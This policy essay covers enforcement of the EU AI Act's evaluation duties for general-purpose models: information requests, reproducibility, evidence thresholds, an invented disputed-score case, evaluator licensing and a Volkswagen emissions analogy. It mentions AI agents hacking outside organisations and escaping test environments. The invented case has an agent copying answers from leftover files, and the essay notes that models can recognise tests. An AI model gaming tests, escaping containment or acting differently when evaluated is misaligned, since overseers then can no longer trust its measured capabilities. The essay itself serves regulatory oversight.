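So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August and says that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) dates them to 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received requests.

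The Office also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, and that the requests covered "external evaluation" among other subjects. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies for more detail in November. The Commission does not appear to have announced an Article 92 evaluation or a fine.

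A Commission spokesperson said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the AI Office has few people to test models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 staff in the evaluation unit, and McNeil (2026) puts the new enforcement team at 38. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 by 2030. For now, the Office will have to rely heavily on outside experts and developers' own results.

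### What the Code of Practice means by rigour

Developers can use the Code of Practice to show that they meet Article 55, although signing it is not conclusive proof. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, require evaluations to have "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts:

- **Internal validity:** the results are as accurate as possible within the test setting, with no flaws of method that could undermine them.
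- **External validity:** the results are a good enough guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
- **Reproducibility:** the same data, code, techniques and conditions give consistent results, so that other people can check them.

The Code gives examples of how a developer might show that its results are reproducible. The developer could have independent third parties reproduce or review the results, securely give the AI Office enough of its data, code and documentation, or use public interfaces, tools and technical standards.

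A third party's reproduction of a result is much stronger evidence than access to the developer's code, because it shows the regulator that two parties agree, while access only means that someone could try to reproduce the result. Use of a public tool such as Inspect is weaker evidence still. The Code also doesn't specify how close results must be to count as "consistent", and nobody has measured the reproducibility limit for most AI tests.

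Appendix 3 of the Code, which covers how to run the evaluations, requires developers to try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it would, for example with better scaffolds, more computation or further training. An outside evaluator that finds a better scaffold may get a much higher score than the developer. That would suggest that the developer had not tried hard enough, but it would not contradict the developer's score, because the conditions were different.

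Testers must also get enough computing power to repeat runs and adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, several times as long as UK AISI and Apollo Research had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A developer must test the model and also have independent outside evaluators test it, with two exceptions. One applies if the developer searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

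The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already accepted as safe. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on every relevant benchmark, "within a negligible margin of error". Chance has a large effect on this comparison, for example when a developer uses five benchmarks of 200 questions each and both models have an even chance of answering each question correctly.

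| Margin allowed | Chance that an equally able model qualifies | Chance that a model 5 points better on every benchmark qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4% | less than 1% |
| 10 points | 90% | 45% |

The exception is almost useless without a margin, but a margin wide enough to absorb chance often lets a more capable model through without any outside test. Larger benchmarks would reduce the problem, because a margin of about 1.4 points would absorb chance if each had 10,000 questions. The Code asks developers to allow for measurement error with a wide safety margin but gives no formula.

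Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Office is enforcing definitions that developers partly set, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. The Code's glossary supports this complaint, since it defines "best practice" as what developers of these models accept as best. She proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make developers disclose their decisions without prescribing them.

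### Binding rules elsewhere

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers laws, guidance, strategies and bills in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Sixteen had at least one provision on evaluating AI.

| Provisions on evaluation | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 136 |
| Recording self-assessment | 90 |
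| Allowing an independent third party | 30 |
| In binding law | 6 |
| In binding law and imposing an evaluation on someone | 4 |
| In binding law and reaching the model's developer | 2 |

Most of the provisions name a type of test but give no benchmark, threshold or definition of failure. An official enforcing such a provision could establish that a company ran a test but not that its model failed it. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on its findings. UK AISI, for example, has no statutory mandate and tests models that companies choose to submit.

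The two provisions that bind developers are Article 55 of the EU's Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act, which took effect in January 2026. Article 30 is much weaker because it tells companies only to make an effort to have "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in health care or hiring, verified or certified in advance. Schwab and colleagues point out that the Korean act does not mention catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons.

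California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk and disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved. The law does not prescribe any test or require third-party evaluation, but the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about catastrophic risk. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

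Federal commitments are voluntary. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Mills reports that a bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create a permanent AI Safety Board and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

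### How much agreement each use needs

A regulator can act against a safe model or fail to act against a dangerous one. If the first mistake costs *F* and the second costs *M*, acting is worthwhile when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds

*F* / (*F* + *M*)

In a hypothetical case, leaving a dangerous model alone would cost society €900 million, and asking questions, ordering safeguards or blocking the release would each lead to that harm being prevented. If the model were safe, the questions would cost €100,000, the safeguards €100 million and the block €600 million. The regulator should then ask questions if the probability of danger is above about 0.01%, order safeguards above 10% and block the release above 40%. Nobody can estimate these costs precisely, but the calculation shows why a result too weak to justify a block can be strong enough to justify a question.

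| Use of a result | Condition in EU law | Agreement between evaluators that it should need |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for information | a formal request under Article 91 | none |
| Opening an inquiry | documents are insufficient, or a systemic risk needs investigating | none |
| Ordering safeguards | an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" | a second party confirms the main finding from the logs or a rerun |
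| Blocking a release | "necessary and appropriate"; for an urgent temporary block, evidence that suffices at first sight | one checked result for a temporary block, an independent rerun for a lasting one |
| Fining | intent or negligence | depends on the offence |

For the first two uses, disagreement between results is itself a good reason to act. If a developer reports 40% and a university reports 60%, the regulator can ask both for their settings before it knows who is right. The European Commission's *Article 91* covers such requests.

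Ordering safeguards requires firmer evidence because safeguards cost money and can make a model less useful to honest customers. A second laboratory that repeats the evaluation does not need to match the first one's score exactly. If the threshold is 50% and two laboratories get 62% and 71% under the same protocol, their scores differ by nine points but both support the order. If they get 47% and 54%, the scores are closer but fall on different sides of the threshold, so the regulator needs more evidence.

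Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model without such an evaluation, subject only to the general test that the measure is necessary and appropriate. This lets the Commission act when a developer refuses to cooperate with an evaluation, but it could also allow a recall on weaker evidence than the Commission needs to request safeguards. The Commission could prevent that by publishing the standard of evidence it will apply.

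Fines are the harshest use in the ranking for most companies that keep their models on sale, but some fines can be imposed without agreement about scores. A developer that refuses access has committed an offence whatever its model can do. If a developer reported a score of 40% when its own logs show 60%, the logs are better evidence than a rerun. A rerun matters more when the Commission accuses a developer of careless testing, because the Commission then has to show what competent testing would have found.

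The amount of agreement needed between laboratories also depends on what the result is supposed to prove. One complete log of a model breaking into a well-defended system, checked for cheating, proves that the model can do it, even if agents at ten other laboratories failed. A claim that a model lacks an ability is much harder to establish, so a regulator should ask for more agreement before it excuses a developer from safeguards than before it orders them. This reasoning is weaker when the danger depends on how often the model succeeds. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts and each attempt costs $10, an attacker would spend about $10,000 per success, and the regulator would need a good estimate of the success rate to judge the danger.

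### A disputed score, from first report to retest

In this invented case, a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves more than half of its 200 hacking tasks. An earlier joint test found a reproducibility standard deviation of 3 percentage points for the protocol at a fixed token budget, which gives a reproducibility limit of 8.4 points.

| Stage | Tester | Tokens per task | Score |
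|---|---|---|---|
| First report | developer | 10 million | 41% |
| Official evaluation | Commission's expert | 50 million | 58% |
| Check at the developer's budget | Commission's expert | 10 million | 44% |
| Correction after the challenge | Commission's expert | 50 million | 55% |
| Retest | second expert | 50 million | 53% |

The developer releases the model without the safeguards. The AI Office asks the developer for its test settings and learns that the developer ran the test once, with 10 million tokens per task. The Commission then appoints an independent expert, who gets 58% with 50 million tokens. The 17-point gap is twice the limit, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

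The expert then repeats the test with the developer's budget and gets 44%, only three percentage points from the developer's score. The two laboratories therefore get similar results when they use the same protocol, and the budget explains most of the original gap. Without this check, they might have argued for weeks over whose software was faulty.

If the Commission suspects that a developer was negligent, it must send the developer preliminary findings before imposing a fine. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. That minimum is about 15 business days, less than the 20 described in the Code as appropriate for an evaluation. A developer that wanted to rerun the test would probably have to ask for an extension, which the Commission can grant.

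The developer's own employees may see only a redacted version of some documents, but outside technical experts it hires can normally read the full case file. In this case, the experts find six successes in the logs in which the agent copied the answer from a file left over from an earlier run. Removing them lowers the number of successes from 116 to 110 and the score to 55%.

The Commission appoints a second expert, who clears the leftover files, repeats the test and gets 53%. The two experts' scores average 54%, with a standard error of about 2.1 points. If laboratories using this protocol averaged 50%, two scores would average 54% or more only about 3% of the time. The evidence that the model is above the 50% threshold is now fairly strong.

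That is enough to justify the safeguards if 50 million tokens is a realistic budget for an attacker. It probably is, since UK AISI's runs of that size cost about $10 on average. The Code also requires developers to match what likely attackers could do.

To impose a fine, the Commission would also have to show that the developer should have known that 10 million tokens was too few. A record showing that the score was still rising when the developer stopped the test would help prove this. If the developer had tried 50 million tokens, seen a score above 50% and left it out of the report, its internal records would be more damaging than either expert's result.

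The implementing regulation gives neither side a right to a retest and sets no margin of error for scores. In this case, the Commission chose to order a retest. The regulation could require a second test whenever the first score differs from a threshold by no more than the reproducibility limit, at least for measures that are not urgent.

Late disputes would be harder to settle. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years plus any time in court. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. By that time the developer may have withdrawn the model. The Code requires developers to keep descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after release, but a description is not enough to rerun the test.

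### Who may test

In many industries, regulators accept test results only from accredited laboratories. An accreditation body checks a laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, looking at its staff, equipment, records, impartiality and ability to estimate the uncertainty of its results. It then accredits the laboratory for particular test methods, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water needs separate accreditation to measure pesticides.

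AI evaluation has few settled methods for which a laboratory could be accredited. An accreditation body could check whether a laboratory runs a fixed set of hacking tasks correctly and scores the logs accurately. Certifying that a laboratory can find the full extent of a new model's capabilities would be much harder, because the methods for doing so change with each generation of models. A laboratory might therefore hold accreditation only for tests that no longer matter much.

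The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. Even a competent laboratory can produce a worthless report if the developer gives it only two days or can veto the findings. A regulator that uses ISO/IEC 17025 to help judge a laboratory could also use AEF-1 to help judge the terms on which the laboratory worked.

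EU rules do not require either. The Code asks outside evaluators to have relevant expertise, technical skill and information security, and lets the developer choose the evaluators. For its own evaluations, the Commission picks experts through an open call, a standing list, public procurement or its scientific panel. It must consider whether an expert has shared owners or staff with a developer, or has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months.

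A strict reading of that test could exclude many of the most experienced evaluators, who learned their trade by working with developers. Tech Policy Press describes many assessment organisations as small and at risk of becoming financially dependent on the companies they assess. The EU has begun to pay for some help itself. Schwab and colleagues report that METR has a contract to support the AI Office's methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

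Proposed laws differ on whether evaluators should need a licence. Bills in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. In the United States, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would let evaluators work without a licence (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, The Next Web, October 2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

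Licensing makes it harder for a developer to choose a lenient evaluator. If three equally good laboratories test a model with a reproducibility standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest of their scores will typically be about 2.5 points below the average. A developer that could choose which report to submit would gain that much from chance alone, and much more by finding a laboratory that used a small token budget. A regulator could also revoke the licence of an evaluator that repeatedly missed dangerous abilities.

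The case against licensing is that there are few capable evaluators and a slow procedure would leave even fewer. Officials might also favour large auditing firms over small research groups, or refuse a licence to a group that had criticised the government. A regulator could get most of the benefit of licensing by choosing who runs tests with legal consequences and requiring that every commissioned report be sent to it. Anyone could still test models independently, and a surprising result from an unlicensed group could prompt questions.

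### What happened with car emissions

Some people want AI developers to have to pass a standard test before selling a product, as car makers have long had to do. In the car makers' laboratory test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust. The fixed pattern helps different laboratories get similar results for the same car.

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests, turn the emission controls fully on during them, and turn the controls down on the road. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, drove three diesel cars with measuring equipment on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, from another maker, was generally at or below it. The US Environmental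 Protection Agency formally accused Volkswagen in September 2015.

The researchers found the problem by testing the cars under different conditions. Repeating the same test in more laboratories would not have revealed it, because the cars would have passed in all of them. AI models can also recognise a test, whether or not their developers intended it, so a regulator needs some tests that differ from the published protocol. These may be harder to arrange than the car tests were, because the researchers could obtain ordinary cars and measure them without the maker's help, whereas most leading AI models run on their developers' computers.

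The EU responded by adding a road test. Because traffic, weather and portable equipment make road results less precise, the law allowed cars to exceed the laboratory limit by a fixed factor. For diesel cars with a limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, the factor started at 2.1, which allowed 168 milligrams, and later fell to 1.43, which allowed 114. Paris, Brussels and Madrid argued in court that this weakened the limit. They won in 2018 but lost on appeal in 2022, when the Court of Justice ruled that the cities had no right to bring the case.

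A similar tolerance would help AI regulators, since everyone would know in advance how far over a threshold a score had to be before the regulator acted. But the emissions tolerance always favoured the manufacturer. For a test of dangerous capabilities, a regulator might do the opposite and require safeguards even when a model scores below the threshold, if the gap is within the margin of error.

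### Whether to set standards now

Paskov and colleagues favour standards but accept that standards alone may mislead. A developer could run an irrelevant test perfectly, and the official standard would make the result look more trustworthy than it was. They have in mind tests like Meta's test of Llama 3, which ignored how easily users could remove the safeguards. The remedy is to require evidence of validity as well as correct procedure. The Code calls for both but lets developers decide how to show validity.

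Early rules may also make poor methods permanent. A regulator that had fixed a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, for example, would have greatly underestimated the best models on UK AISI's hacking tasks. Developers would have had little reason to test with more tokens than the rule required, and changing a formal standard can take years.

This objection is much weaker against common rules for record-keeping and statistics, which change slowly. A regulator could put the details that change quickly in an annex that expires after a year, so the old numbers would lapse even if it forgot to update them.

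*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) raises the more basic problem that existing benchmarks may not cover the risks the law addresses. The study used a language model to compare almost 195,000 questions from widely used benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies listed for the Code. The largest share of questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and none tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. Even if two laboratories got identical results on all these benchmarks, the AI Office would learn nothing from them about loss of control.

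The study covered only public benchmarks, and most tests for these dangers are private or involve agents, so actual coverage is better than zero. But it shows that a regulator should not simply adopt the most popular benchmarks. Officials should first decide which dangers they need to measure, then pay for new tests where none exist, and standardise a test only after several laboratories have tried it.

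Waiting for better science also has drawbacks. Other companies will infer what is acceptable from the AI Office's early decisions, so those decisions will become informal standards without the public comment that a written standard would receive. Developers' own practices will fill whatever gaps remain. According to an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, the most demanding duties already rest on what developers declare about themselves, and the EU should build the capacity to check claims such as evaluation results. Common records would make that checking much easier for a team of fewer than 40 people.
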